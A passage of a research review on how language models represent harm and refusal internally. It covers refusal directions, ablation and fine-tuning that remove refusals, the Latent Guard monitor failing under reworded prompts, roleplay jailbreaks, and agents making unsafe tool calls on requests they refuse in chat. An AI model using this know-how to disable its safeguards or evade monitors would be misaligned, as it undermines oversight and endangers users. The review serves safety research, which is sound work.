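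Training on harmless data also seems to affect more than the last layer. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable while Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) studied 138 models fine-tuned on harmless data. For each original model, they trained a linear classifier to separate harmful from harmless requests by their activations, then applied it unchanged to the fine-tuned versions. At the last token before the answer, the gap between the two kinds of request shrank to a median of 38% of its original size in models that clearly complied more with harmful requests after fine-tuning, compared with 87% in the others.

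The two groups began to differ between 30% and 69% of the way through the network, and by the halfway point in five of the eight original models. In training runs that ended with weakened refusals, the gap had already fallen to 50% after 25 of the 200 steps, and it ended at 45%. Compliance with harmful requests had risen by 9 percentage points at step 25 and by 22 at the end.

This order of events fits the idea that the change in activations caused the loss of refusals, but Cao and colleagues only measured activations and make no causal claim. Some of the shrinkage is also unrelated to safety, because a classifier for request length lost separation at the same token. Several tokens earlier, at the end of the request itself, the activations for harmful and harmless requests remained as far apart as before.

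*Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (Weng, He and colleagues, 2026) independently supports a broader version of the routing account. The researchers compared 18 base models with their instruction-tuned versions. They measured how much each attention and MLP layer's output made refusal tokens more likely relative to compliance tokens, then subtracted the effect on harmless prompts from the effect on harmful ones.

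The MLPs' total contribution was larger after post-training in all 18 pairs. The final quarter of the network supplied a median of 23% of the positive MLP contribution in base models and 64% in instruction-tuned models. The change was fairly specific to refusal. MLPs raised refusal words 1.1 times as much as comparable sets of other words in base models, and 4.2 times as much after post-training.

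Weng and colleagues also intervened by changing attention outputs in earlier layers, which shifted the preference for refusal at the output. Resetting later MLP outputs to their original values removed much of this shift, while resetting later attention outputs removed less. This suggests that the MLPs turn information from attention into a refusal.

The exact depth is less certain, partly because the main comparison used different prompt formats for the two sets of models. When Weng and colleagues gave six pairs identical inputs, the MLP contribution still grew in all six, but its distribution over layers varied. The measure also applies the final output step to earlier layers, so it may miss contributions that affect the output only after a later layer processes them. The three studies together place the relevant computation in the middle and late layers, and give little reason to single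 out the last layer.

### Whether the copied state is one direction

If the line between the clusters explains the effect of copying, copying along a single direction should produce most of that effect. Lee and colleagues tested something close to this by taking the differences between the original and damaged states over a set of prompts, finding the direction that accounted for most of the differences, and copying only the component along that direction.

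| Model and layer | Refusals, full state (%) | Refusals, one direction (%) | Refusals, everything else (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, 18 of 32 | 90 | 35 | 28 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 26 of 32 | 95 | 3 | 68 |
| Yi-1.5-9B, 40 of 48 | 85 | 17 | 3 |
| OLMo-2-13B, 17 of 40 | 93 | 82 | 5 |
| OLMo-2-13B, 22 of 40 | 100 | 100 | 0 |

One direction was nearly enough in OLMo but far from enough in Llama and Yi. In Yi, neither part worked well alone, so refusals there seem to require both. The direction comes from differences between two models, so it may not match the difference-in-means direction between harmful and harmless prompts.

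Adding the original model's refusal direction to the damaged model also gave mixed results. In Llama, the best setting restored refusals to 37%, compared with 92% in the original. In Qwen2.5-14B, one setting restored them to 98%, but the model then refused 66% of plainly harmless requests, none of which the original had refused.

### Locating damage does not protect refusals

Freezing the layers up to the depth of the step in Lee and colleagues' results did not protect refusals during later training. When they trained the models this way on 100 harmful examples, refusals still fell to 4% or less in all six. They then repeated the patching to find where refusals returned.

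| Model | Layers | Refusals return at layer, nothing frozen | Last frozen layer | Refusals return at layer, with freezing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 15 | 17 | 27–28 |
| Tulu-3-8B | 32 | 15 | 15 | 17 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 32 | 15–18 | 16 | 18 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 40 | 19 | 20 | 22–23 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 48 | 31 | 31 | 35–40 |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 48 | 36–40 | 39 | 43 |

Part of this shift follows directly from freezing the layers. The two models are identical up to the last frozen layer, so copying a state there changes nothing, and refusals can return only at a later layer. In Llama, they return at least ten layers past the frozen ones, which is better evidence that training removed refusals in a different way. Patching therefore shows where a particular round of training removed refusals, and other training can remove them elsewhere.

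With only five harmful examples, the frozen Llama model still refused 91–96% of harmful requests, compared with at most 5% without freezing. Freezing also helped more at 100 examples than phrase matching showed. Llama Guard rated 30% of the frozen models' replies safe even though they contained no standard refusal phrase, compared with 7% for the unfrozen models. Many of these replies restated the request and called it illegal or unethical.

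### Recovery with a few examples

If fine-tuning damages the route to refusal but leaves the rest intact, refusals should be easy to restore. Guo and colleagues found that after fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, training on ten safety examples brought the attack success rate back to 0%. After fine-tuning on 5,000 harmless examples, 50 safety examples were enough.

Starting each reply with a fixed refusal phrase also helped, without any change to the weights. It lowered the attack success rate from 85.7% to 34.9% in one of the two Llama models with extra safety training, and from 59.6% to 2.1% in the other. Guo and colleagues argue that the model must still have its knowledge about safety, because a fixed phrase adds none.

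Both results fit the routing account, but they support it less strongly than they appear to. A model that has begun with an apology will tend to continue with a refusal whether or not the request is harmful, and ten examples might teach it to refuse more in general. Guo and colleagues found little change in most tests of general ability after recovery, but they did not measure how often the model refused harmless requests, so it is unclear how much of the recovery depends on the model's ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

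Lee and colleagues did check for over-refusal when they tested a different repair. In each weight matrix, they removed the two strongest directions of the change made by the damaging training. Over 12 runs on three models, average refusals of harmful requests rose from 1% to 94%, close to the original 95.5%, and refusals of harmless XSTest prompts stayed below 1%. Removing two random directions had no effect, but random directions also account for less of the weight change.

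The repaired models could still distinguish the two kinds of request, so the damage had not erased that ability, but the repair worked less well after longer damaging training. In Llama-3.1-8B, it restored refusals to 85% after one pass over the damaging training data and to 34% after eight. The repair failed completely when the training was designed to spread the weight change over more directions.

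### Backup neurons

Chen and colleagues tested whether copying a set of neurons is sufficient to make a model safer. Testing whether neurons are necessary for refusal is harder because models contain backups. In *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) designed a search that accounts for these backups. They applied it to ten vision-language models, which accept images as well as text and have 2 billion to 32 billion parameters.

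The search uses only one model. Li and colleagues first used linear classifiers to narrow about a million candidates to the roughly 2,000 whose activations differed most between harmful requests the model refused and safe requests it answered. For the highest-ranked candidates, they then replaced the neuron's activation with its average over safe requests, which moves one coordinate of an unsafe input to the centre of the safe cluster. They measured how much each replacement lowered the probability that the response would start with a refusal, averaged over 250 harmful requests.

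With 500 tests and a 5% threshold, about 25 neurons with no real effect would pass by chance. Li and colleagues therefore compared each effect with those of 300 control neurons and applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false positives among the neurons that pass. They then fixed the confirmed neurons at their safe averages and repeated the search twice to reveal any backups.

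The three rounds found between 48 and 130 neurons per model, less than 0.01% of the total. The first round found 38–78% of them, so a single search would have missed many neurons that matter only when others are disabled. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, for example, the rounds found 76, 22 and 7.

Replacing all the confirmed neurons together lowered the refusal rate by 9 to 33 percentage points on held-out requests from the same sources, and by 2 to 21 points on a different dataset. Accuracy on MMLU changed by at most 0.3 points in the seven models tested. The neurons therefore contribute to refusal and are not needed for general ability, but most refusals usually remained. Either three rounds did not find all the backups, or much of refusal depends on many neurons whose individual effects are too small to detect.

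That may also help explain why Li and colleagues found about a hundred neurons per model while Chen and colleagues needed 20,000. Li and colleagues looked for neurons that each affect the first word of a refusal in a model that already refuses, whereas Chen and colleagues had to reproduce the effect of safety training over whole answers in a model that lacked it.

For harmful images paired with a neutral question, the same search found zero to nine neurons per model, and replacing them had little consistent effect on new images. Li and colleagues infer that refusals triggered by images depend on a more widely distributed mechanism. Removing a few neurons would be a poor test of whether such a mechanism is necessary for refusal.

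In some models, the text neurons also affected the wording of refusals more than the decision to refuse. In Gemma-4-31B, replacing them lowered refusals on the second dataset by 23.5 points according to phrase matching, but by only 2 points according to a judge model that read the replies. In Qwen3-VL-2B, the drops were 22.5 and 21 points, so most of the drop in refusal phrases came from the model no longer refusing.

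## Recognising harm and deciding to refuse

A model might place a request in the unsafe cluster because it has recognised the request as harmful, or because it is about to refuse. The two coincide on most test prompts, since safety-trained models refuse most harmful requests and answer most harmless ones. A difference-in-means direction computed from such prompts could therefore represent harm, refusal or a mixture of both. If the clusters represent harm, a model could recognise a request as harmful and still answer it, and moving the clusters further apart would not necessarily produce more refusals.

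### Two positions in the prompt

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, compared activations in Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last token of the whole prompt, including the fixed tokens that the chat format adds after the instruction. At both positions, attention gives the model access to the entire instruction. The team had noticed that models refused far fewer harmful instructions when the fixed tokens were missing, which suggested that refusal forms at those tokens.

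The researchers sorted instructions without jailbreaks by whether they were harmful and whether the model refused them. Refused harmful instructions defined one cluster, and accepted harmless instructions defined the other. The researchers then checked which cluster the model's mistakes fell into, meaning the harmful instructions it accepted and the harmless ones it refused. An accepted harmful instruction, for example, should fall in the first cluster if the clusters reflect harmfulness, but in the second if they reflect refusal.

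| Instruction | Closer cluster at the end of the instruction | Closer cluster at the end of the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful but accepted | Refused harmful | Accepted harmless |
| Harmless but refused | Accepted harmless | Refused harmful |

Activations at the end of the instruction therefore group by whether the instruction is harmful, and activations at the end of the prompt group by whether the model will refuse. Zhao and colleagues also examined neighbouring tokens. The last token of the instruction was the only one where, in all the models, harmful instructions that the model accepted grouped with other harmful instructions and harmless instructions that it refused grouped with other harmless ones.

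They acknowledge another possible explanation for the pattern at the end of the prompt. The activations there might still represent harm, and the model might have made its mistakes because it misjudged how harmful those instructions were.

The labels also have a problem. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour* (Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar, 2026) points out that Zhao and colleagues labelled the examples for the end of the instruction by running the models without the fixed tokens. Mishra and colleagues repeated such runs on 18 models and found that the drop in refusals mostly reflected a loss of coherence. In Llama-3-8B, the number of harmful instructions counted as accepted rose from 39 to 226, but the share of these that the model had really complied with fell from 88% to 10%. Many "accepted" harmful instructions may therefore have received nonsense.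 The model might have refused them with the full prompt, which would explain why they sit near other refused harmful instructions.

### Prompts on which models disagree

Mishra and colleagues avoided this problem by keeping the full prompt and comparing models with one another. They computed a harm score with Latent Guard, a monitor that Zhao and colleagues had built from the clusters. For an activation h at each layer, the score is

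cos(h, harmful mean) − cos(h, harmless mean)

averaged over all layers. A positive score means that the prompt is closer to the harmful cluster.

Take two models, A and B, and only those prompts that exactly one of them refuses. Let π_AB be the probability that A's score ranks a prompt A refused above a prompt A answered, and let π_BA be the same quantity for B. The test statistic is

Π = π_AB + π_BA − 1

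If the scores reflect only features of the request that both models represent in the same way, Π is 0. For example, if such a shared score gives 0.7 for A, it must give 0.3 for B, because B answered every prompt that A refused. If each score follows its own model's decisions, both values could be 0.7, and Π would be 0.4.

Across 78 pairs of models, the median Π was 0.04 at the end of the instruction and 0.23 at the end of the prompt. The probability that the reply opens with a refusal word, which is a direct measure of the decision, gave 0.45. These results support the distinction between the two positions without relying on the mislabelled examples.

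At the end of the prompt, Π also rose with depth, from at most 0.01 in the first 30% of layers to 0.23–0.26 in the last 30%. The decision thus becomes visible at roughly the depth where copied activations began to restore refusals in Lee and colleagues' experiments.

A harmless prompt that asks for synonyms of "happy" that the user can "murder" in an essay illustrates the difference. Llama-3-8B answered it, and Latent Guard flagged it only at the end of the instruction. Gemma-3-12B refused it, and Latent Guard flagged it only at the end of the prompt. The score at the end of the prompt matched each model's decision, while Llama's score at the end of the instruction seems to have reacted to the word "murder". What Zhao and colleagues call harmfulness may therefore partly reflect a prompt's wording.

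### The reply-inversion experiment

Zhao and colleagues used steering to test what a direction does, since clusters alone cannot show this. They define the harmfulness direction as the mean activation at the end of harmful instructions minus the mean at the end of harmless ones. The refusal direction comes from the end of the prompt. In Llama 2, the two directions are nearly perpendicular, with a cosine similarity of only about 0.1.

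Adding either direction to a harmless instruction makes the models refuse it, so counting refusals cannot distinguish the two directions. The reply-inversion experiment uses a question for which recognising harm and refusing call for opposite words. After the instruction, the prompt asks whether following the instruction could cause harm, and tells the model to reply "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. A model that judges the instruction harmful should therefore say "Certainly", a word of agreement.

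Zhao and colleagues give two examples in their conference slides:

| Request | No steering | Harmfulness direction | Refusal direction added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make a cake | No | Certainly (direction added) | No |
| Make a bomb | Certainly | No (direction subtracted) | No |

The harmfulness direction changes the answer as a changed judgment of harm would. Adding the refusal direction leaves the answer for the cake at "No", but this is weak evidence by itself, because the direction might have no effect on this kind of prompt. The bomb example is more informative, because adding the refusal direction changes the answer from "Certainly" to "No". If the direction represented harm, it should have reinforced "Certainly". This result is consistent with the refusal direction making negative words more likely, whatever they mean in context.

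Refusal and moral judgment are more clearly separate in some models than in others. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) compares the refusal direction with a direction that separates approving from disapproving moral judgments, both taken at the token where the model is about to reply. Their cosine similarity was 0.08 in Llama-3.1-8B, 0.10 in OLMo-3-7B and 0.32 in Qwen2.5-7B. Activations at that token vary along so few directions that the similarity between unrelated directions can reach 0.41–0.51 by chance. The two decisions therefore look separate in Llama and OLMo, but the evidence for Qwen is weaker.

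### Whether "No" is a refusal

Zhao and colleagues plotted the share of "No" replies in this experiment as a refusal rate. A commenter called jamies on the forum LessWrong objected that a model that says "No" has answered the question, not refused to answer it. If steering along the refusal direction mostly produces "No", then it isn't producing refusals, which might undermine the claim that the direction controls refusal at all.

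Zhao, the paper's first author, replied that the "refusal direction" is named mainly for what steering along it does. Zhao hypothesised that models learn during fine-tuning to refuse by using certain words, and that the direction mostly encodes the signal to output those words. Depending on the context, the output can be an apology or a plain "No". The commenter then asked what would happen if the prompt did not demand one of two words. Zhao expected that the model would sometimes ignore the question and decline, and sometimes still give an answer close to "No".

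The reply preserves the difference between the two directions, but it concedes that the refusal direction is something shallower than a decision not to help. There is also some evidence against this shallower reading. Llama-3 8B could still repeat a refusal sentence after Arditi and colleagues ablated the direction, so the model does not need the direction to produce the words. The direction may still promote them when nothing else in the prompt calls for them. An inversion experiment with free-form replies would help to settle this.

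### Latent Guard under rewording

If a model represents harm separately from its decision to refuse, developers could use the harm representation to catch requests that the model wrongly answers. Latent Guard is designed to do this by reading activations at the end of the instruction. Zhao and colleagues report that it matched or outperformed Llama Guard 3 8B on several kinds of jailbreak. With Qwen2, it correctly classified 75% of prompts that used persuasion, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3.

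Mishra and colleagues tested it on 2,248 prompts whose wording pointed the wrong way, such as harmful requests with a respectable justification and harmless ones with alarming words. A monitor can catch more harmful prompts just by flagging more of everything. They therefore set each monitor's threshold so that it flagged as many harmless prompts as the model itself refused, a median of 4.5%. These are medians over the 15 models:

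| Detector | Harmful prompts caught (%) |
|---|---|
| The model's own refusals | 32.1 |
| Latent Guard, end of the instruction | 22.5 |
| Latent Guard, end of the prompt | 43.9 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 39.5 |

In its original design, Latent Guard caught fewer harmful prompts than the model refused. Moving it to the end of the prompt nearly doubled the share it caught, but there it follows the model's decision, so it cannot check it independently. Part of its advantage over the model also came from refusals that phrase matching had missed. Of 135 replies to harmful prompts that phrase matching had counted as answers, another language model found harmful help in only 13.

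The original version remained weak even with more training data. With 2,000 examples of each kind, it ranked a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one 65% of the time, compared with 75% for a classifier that only counted words and word pairs. A linear classifier trained on the same activations reached 81%, but a classifier that used general-purpose sentence embeddings instead of the model's activations reached 79%. Much of the harm signal at the end of the instruction is therefore available from the text itself. The activations had a clear advantage only on requests with persuasive justifications, where the linear classifier outperformed the comparable text classifier in all 15 models.

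A high harm score on a jailbreak may come partly from the disguise and not from the harmful request inside it. When Mishra and colleagues set thresholds on plain harmless prompts, their linear classifier flagged 72–79% of the disguised harmful prompts that models had answered, but also 35% of the reworded harmless prompts. This complicates Zhao and colleagues' conclusion that some jailbreaks suppress refusal without changing the model's judgment of harm, which they based on finding that jailbreaks generally lowered the refusal signal while the harm signal stayed high for some of them.

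### Answering requests that the model represents as harmful

Comparing harmful and harmless requests in the same disguise removes this problem. Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026), in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, did this for prompts that set a request within a role or a fictional scene. They paired each harmful request with a harmless one of the same topic and form, then measured the difference between the mean activations of the two groups, with and without the roleplay. If r is the difference without roleplay and δ is the difference with it, their score is

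ρ = (δ · r) / (r · r)

A score near 1 means the original difference remains at about full strength, and 0 means none of it remains. If r is (4, 0) and δ is (1, 2), the score is 4/16 = 0.25. The two groups still differ, but mostly along a direction that did not separate them before.

Across three model families, two collections of harmful requests and four roleplay templates, the difference stayed strong at the request in successful jailbreaks. At the tokens just before the reply, it shrank and turned away from its original direction. It was also weaker along that direction when the model dropped its refusal than when it still refused.

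Chowdhury and colleagues then restored the lost part of the difference at those last tokens, and refusals returned. The weakened signal is therefore a likely cause of the failure, not just a by-product of compliance. The result also suggests strengthening the connection between the two representations. *HARC* attempts this by training models to couple the harmfulness and refusal directions.

Translating a harmful request can have a similar effect to a jailbreak. Multilingual models often answer harmful requests in less widely represented languages that they would refuse in English. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (Kompella and Mahajan, 2026) studied Sarvam-30B, a model built for Indian languages as well as English, and found that its harm direction was nevertheless almost the same in English and the Indian languages, with a cosine similarity of about 0.9 at layer 11. Steering along that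 direction changed refusals. Cosine similarity compares only orientation, so harmful requests in some languages might still lie less far along the shared direction.

Further training can also remove refusals while leaving the harm representation largely in place. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned models to accept harmful instructions and found that this barely changed how the models represented the instructions' harmfulness. Harmless fine-tuning seems to have a similar effect. Guo and colleagues found that the refusal signal still rose through the late layers after such training, and Cao and colleagues found that the gap at the end of the request remained.

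### Altered models that keep the separation

The most direct evidence that separation is not enough for refusal comes from models that other developers have altered to refuse less. In *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis*, Messenger (2026) surveyed 14 models (seven ordinary instruction-tuned, two base and five altered). For each model, Messenger projected the final-token activations for 16 matched pairs of harmful and harmless prompts onto the difference-in-means direction. The separation is the distance between the harmful and harmless means, measured in pooled standard deviations. Messenger then counted how often each model complied with 20 harmful requests.

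| Models | Separation | Compliance (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Six instruction-tuned models | 4.55–8.37 | 5–57 |
| One instruction-tuned model | 1.39 | 95 |
| Two base models | 0.48–0.69 | 75–88 |
| Three altered models | 1.32–3.33 | 82–95 |
| Two altered models | 4.54 and 5.45 | 100 and 97 |

The two altered models in the last row separated harmful from harmless prompts about as well as several models that usually refuse, but they complied with nearly everything. The direction that separates the clusters had rotated somewhat in one of them and was largely unchanged in the other. A later step must therefore turn the separation into a refusal, and the alterations seem to have disabled that step.

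Across all 14 models, greater separation was only loosely associated with less compliance. The linear correlation was −0.55 (p = 0.04), and the rank correlation was −0.42 (p = 0.13), which could easily be due to chance. The separations are imprecise because they rest on 16 pairs. The 95% intervals for the two exceptional models were 2.53–6.61 and 2.36–6.08, so their true separation could be well below that of an ordinary model. Messenger measured only one token per prompt, so the survey cannot show whether the surviving clusters represent harm or refusal.

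The clusters could still help cause refusals in unaltered models. A model can rely on a harm representation to refuse, then stop refusing when training breaks the link between that representation and refusal.

### How much of the harm representation refusal uses

Reblitz-Richardson studied this connection in OLMo-3-7B, whose developer, Ai2, has released checkpoints from throughout training. During pre-training, the model learned a representation of moral content, such as whether an action in a story is right or wrong. Later training rotated this representation once and did not change it again.

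The refusal direction, by contrast, had a cosine similarity of only 0.155 with the corresponding direction in the base model, so it mostly formed during later training. Arditi and colleagues' finding that base models' activations already differ along the chat model's refusal direction can still hold. For example, if the base model's mean difference has length 10, a cosine of 0.155 leaves a difference of 1.55 along the later refusal direction.

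Ablating the refusal direction in OLMo-3 lowered refusals from 25% to 0%, while its score on moral judgments barely changed (0.75 before and 0.73 after). The model stopped refusing but could still tell right from wrong. This is a weaker test than it would be on a model that refuses nearly everything, because OLMo-3 refused only a quarter of the requests before the ablation.

To find what refusal depends on in OLMo-3, Reblitz-Richardson copied larger and larger parts of the model's moral representation between the two requests in each of 42 matched pairs. Copying more had a larger effect on moral judgments, but the effect on refusals stopped growing once the copy included a single harm direction. About three-quarters of the influence on refusals came from outside the moral representation. Refusal in OLMo-3 therefore depends on the harm signal but on little else in the moral representation.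 The finding may not generalise, since Llama-3.1-8B's refusals depended on moral content more broadly in a similar comparison.

### From refusing in chat to acting with tools

An agent is a model that can act through tools, for example by sending a payment or retrieving a medical record. *Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an agent's decision to refuse a request in chat also governs what it does with tools. The study used 2,304 prompts about finance, healthcare, education and law. Each request came in three versions: as a chat message, with tools available, and with tools and added pressure to comply. Tool calls were classified as unsafe using twenty fixed rules, which covered actions such as requesting protected data or supplying a false approval.

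The main measure is the share of harmful requests refused in chat for which the same model made an unsafe call when it had tools. Rarely refusing in chat does not by itself raise or lower this number. The last two columns below come from a patching experiment.

| Model | Harmful requests refused in chat (%) | Of these, unsafe call with tools (%) | Unsafe calls stopped by patching (%) | Stopped because the model made no call (%) |
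|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75 | 52 | 24 | 15 |
| Mistral-7B | 44 | 29 | 20 | 13 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76 | 23 | 13 | 9 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 63 | 13 | 90 | 87 |
| Command R 7B | 67 | 10 | 34 | 29 |

Every model sometimes did what it had refused to do in chat. Command R's figure is low partly because it called a tool on only 11% of harmful requests, though every one of those calls was unsafe. Extra pressure raised the share to 66% in Qwen and 35% in Mistral but not in the other three models, so most of the gap between what models refuse in chat and what they do exists without it. Safety reminders in the system prompt reduced the share in all five models, from 25% to 3% in Gemma but only from 63% to 39% in Qwen.

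The tools may not be the whole cause. The versions with tools also named specific tools and asked the model to use them, so their wording differed from that of the chat versions.

Gupta and colleagues next examined the refusal direction at the last token of the prompt. With tools available, activations along it fell in four of the five models, and in all five a lower value predicted an unsafe call. In the patching experiment, they reset the component along this direction to its value in the matching chat prompt. This stopped nearly all unsafe calls only in Gemma, which made few to begin with, suggesting that the weakened refusal signal doesn't fully explain the unsafe calls in the other models. Most of the prevented calls were cases where the model no longer used a tool, and 80–96% of the calls that remained were unsafe. The direction seems to have more effect on whether a model acts than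 on whether its actions are safe.

A better choice of direction might have recovered more. Gupta and colleagues took their directions from layers 81–84% of the way through each network, whereas Arditi and colleagues limited their search to the first 80%. Only the direction for Command R passed the check that ablation leaves replies to harmless prompts nearly unchanged. In Qwen, ablation raised refusals in chat from 78% to 94%, although removing a refusal direction should lower them.

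Their measurements also provide evidence about how separate harm and refusal are. They computed one direction from harmful and benign requests, and another from harmful requests that the model refused and harmful requests that it answered, both at the last token. The cosine similarity between the two directions was 0.69–0.86, far above the 0.1 that Zhao and colleagues found in Llama 2. Zhao and colleagues used a different model, but they also took their two directions from different tokens. A model may represent related information along different directions at different tokens, so a low cosine between directions from different tokens is weak evidence that the concepts are separate. At the token where the reply begins, a direction computed from harmful and harmless requests probably contains a good deal of information about both harm and refusal.

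## How many directions control refusal, and how training changes them

Most of the experiments so far change one direction at a time, usually the difference-in-means direction between harmful and harmless requests. When this works, it shows that the direction can control refusal, but other directions might control it too. Developers need to monitor only one direction if refusal depends on that direction alone, but if it depends on several, an input could be on the harmful side of one and the harmless side of another.

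### Searching for directions

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, found directions by optimisation instead of averaging. They started from a random vector and adjusted it to meet three goals, keeping the model's weights fixed. Adding the vector should make the model refuse harmless requests. Ablating it should make the model answer harmful requests and leave its replies to harmless ones unchanged.

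In models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, ablating the optimised direction reduced refusals about as well as ablating the difference-in-means direction and had fewer side effects. Across seven models, TruthfulQA scores fell by an average of 3.1 points with the optimised direction and 5.6 points with the difference-in-means direction. So part of the drop that Arditi and colleagues saw on this test probably came from information in the difference-in-means direction that has little to do with refusal.

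### Refusal cones

Wollschläger and colleagues then looked for whole regions of directions that control refusal. They searched for N perpendicular vectors b₁, …, b_N of length one, such that every vector of the form

r = λ₁b₁ + … + λ_N b_N, with no λ below zero and at least one above it,

controls refusal. These vectors form a cone. With b₁ = (1, 0) and b₂ = (0, 1), for example, the cone is the upper-right quarter of the plane, which contains (0.6, 0.8) but not (0.6, −0.8). Negative multiples are excluded because they would push against refusal.

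To test a cone, they drew 256 vectors from it and measured the effect of ablating each one. They found cones of up to five dimensions in every model they tested. But the weakest vectors became less effective as the number of dimensions grew, and this happened sooner in small models. Larger models may have more room for separate directions because their residual streams are wider, with 5,120 numbers in the largest Qwen2.5 model they tested and 1,536 in the smallest.

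Vectors from the same cone also seem to affect somewhat different prompts. In Gemma 2 2B, trying a few vectors on each prompt and keeping the most effective one worked better than using one direction to generate the same number of randomly varied replies and keeping the most effective reply. With many attempts, random variation in the replies mattered more than the choice of vector.

A five-dimensional cone of refusal directions could reflect fewer than five mechanisms, because perpendicular vectors can all partly align with one common direction. Five perpendicular vectors can each have a cosine similarity of 1/√5 (about 0.45) with the same direction, and every vector in their cone then has at least that similarity with it. Some vectors in the cone may therefore affect refusal by moving activations along that one direction.

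### Why perpendicular directions can affect each other

Within a single layer, perpendicular directions do not interfere. If r and v are perpendicular and v has length one, ablating v leaves the component along r unchanged:

r · (h − (v·h)v) = r · h

Later layers can still connect v and r, because each layer takes the whole activation as input and can change the r component based on the v component. Suppose an activation has a component of 3 along v and 1 along r, and the next layer adds the v component to the r component. Normally, the r component becomes 4. If an experimenter ablates v first, the next layer adds nothing and the r component stays at 1, so the ablation removes three-quarters of the later signal along r.

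Wollschläger and colleagues found a refusal direction perpendicular to the difference-in-means direction. Ablating either one weakened the other in later layers.

They therefore propose a stricter criterion, representational independence, which two directions meet if ablating either one leaves the cosine similarity between the activations and the other unchanged at every layer. They searched with a penalty for violating this condition and found several directions that were nearly independent of the difference-in-means direction and of one another. Ablating each one reduced refusals more than ablating a random direction did, although directions found later in the search were weaker.

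The best evidence that these directions act through different mechanisms is that their effects add up. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating more of them together reduced refusals further, and ablating four had a larger effect than ablating the difference-in-means direction. Ablating several difference-in-means directions from different layers did not reduce refusals more than ablating one.

An optimised vector might still change behaviour through a mechanism that real text never activates. Wollschläger and colleagues tested this by optimising text suffixes to weaken one of the independent directions. The suffixes weakened it, and the model complied with 36% of harmful requests, about as often as when the researchers ablated the direction. Text input alone can therefore move activations along this direction. But the optimisation also rewarded compliant answers, so the 36% cannot be attributed to this direction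 alone.

### Directions for different kinds of refusal

Models also refuse requests for reasons other than safety. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* computed separate difference-in-means directions from 11 sets of prompts. Some sets contained requests for help with crime or hate speech. Others contained requests that exceeded the model's abilities, assumed it had a body or left out necessary information. One set contained harmless requests that models tend to refuse by mistake.

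In Gemma-2-9B, pairs of these refusal directions typically had a cosine similarity of 0.4–0.6, though some pairs were nearly perpendicular. The safety-related directions were the most similar to one another, and the directions for refusals due to missing abilities or information formed a second group.

Steering with each direction nevertheless had almost the same effect. The test used 100 prompts that the model should refuse and 100 that it should answer, chosen so that the unmodified model handled half of each set correctly. In Gemma, all 11 directions raised the refusal rate to at least 92% on both sets. The replies differed mainly in wording. For example, a direction from prompts that assumed the model had a body made it emphasise that it was not human, while one from incomplete requests made it reply briefly with confusion.

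The refusal rates are similar partly because the steering strength was high, which can hide differences between directions. One exception was the direction from incomplete requests in Qwen-7B, which left refusals at 50% and 47%, about the same as without steering.

Ablation revealed larger differences. The table gives the share of prompts correctly refused before ablation that the model no longer refused afterward.

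| Source of ablated direction | Qwen-7B (%) | Llama-3-8B (%) | Gemma-2-9B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General safety prompts | 12.5 | 14.1 | 1.8 |
| Hate speech | 6.5 | 19.1 | 0.4 |
| Requests beyond the model's abilities | 0.9 | 14.5 | 3.1 |
| Harmless prompts refused by mistake | 73.5 | 32.9 | 4.0 |
| Mixture of all 11 sets | 87.1 | 69.5 | 81.1 |

Only the direction from the mixture worked well in all three models. The values in the first row are lower than earlier results would suggest. They are also hard to reconcile with the paper's report that ablating a safety direction removed most refusals of safety-related prompts, unless such prompts made up only a small part of the test.

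### One control with many directions

A simple geometry can produce all of these results. Suppose refusal depends on the component along one shared direction s, and each category's direction combines s with something specific to that category:

r_k = 0.7s + 0.71u_k

Here the category-specific parts u_k have length one and are perpendicular to s and to one another, so any two category directions have a cosine similarity of 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, which is within the range observed in Gemma.

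The table starts from an activation with a component of 10 along s and zero along every u_k. It shows how the component along s changes when an experimenter rescales a direction to length one and adds 10 times the result, or ablates the direction.

| Direction | Component along s after addition | Component along s after ablation |
|---|---|---|
| One category | 17 | 5.1 |
| Average of 11 categories | 19.6 | 0.9 |
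| s itself | 20 | 0 |

Adding any category direction increases the component along s by a similar amount, so steering has nearly the same effect with each. Ablating one category direction removes only about half of that component (0.7² = 0.49). If the model refuses whenever the component exceeds 3, it will still refuse. Averaging the directions largely cancels their category-specific parts, so ablating the average removes almost all of the component along s.

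The cones and the single control are also compatible because the two studies measured different things. Wollschläger and colleagues asked which vectors can change the decision to refuse, and many vectors can change the same decision. The steering tests counted refusals, and a refusal rate can't show whether two directions work through different mechanisms or produce different kinds of refusal.

### Evidence from sparse features

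A sparse autoencoder shows in more detail what these directions contain. It is a separate network trained to rewrite each activation as the sum of a few features from a long list, each with its own direction. For each set of prompts, *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* picked the ten features that were active more often on correctly refused prompts than on correctly answered ones.

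Steering along the average of these ten features increased refusals of both harmful and benign prompts in Gemma, while random features had much weaker effects. The results were less clear in Llama, which refused 98% of benign prompts but only 59% of harmful ones when steered with the features from crime-related prompts.

Some features recurred across all 11 sets, while many others, such as those related to legal disclaimers, appeared in only a few. Directions rebuilt from each set's refusal features had an average cosine similarity of 0.85–0.97 with the original directions. These results fit the geometry above, with the recurring features corresponding to s and the rarer ones to u_k.

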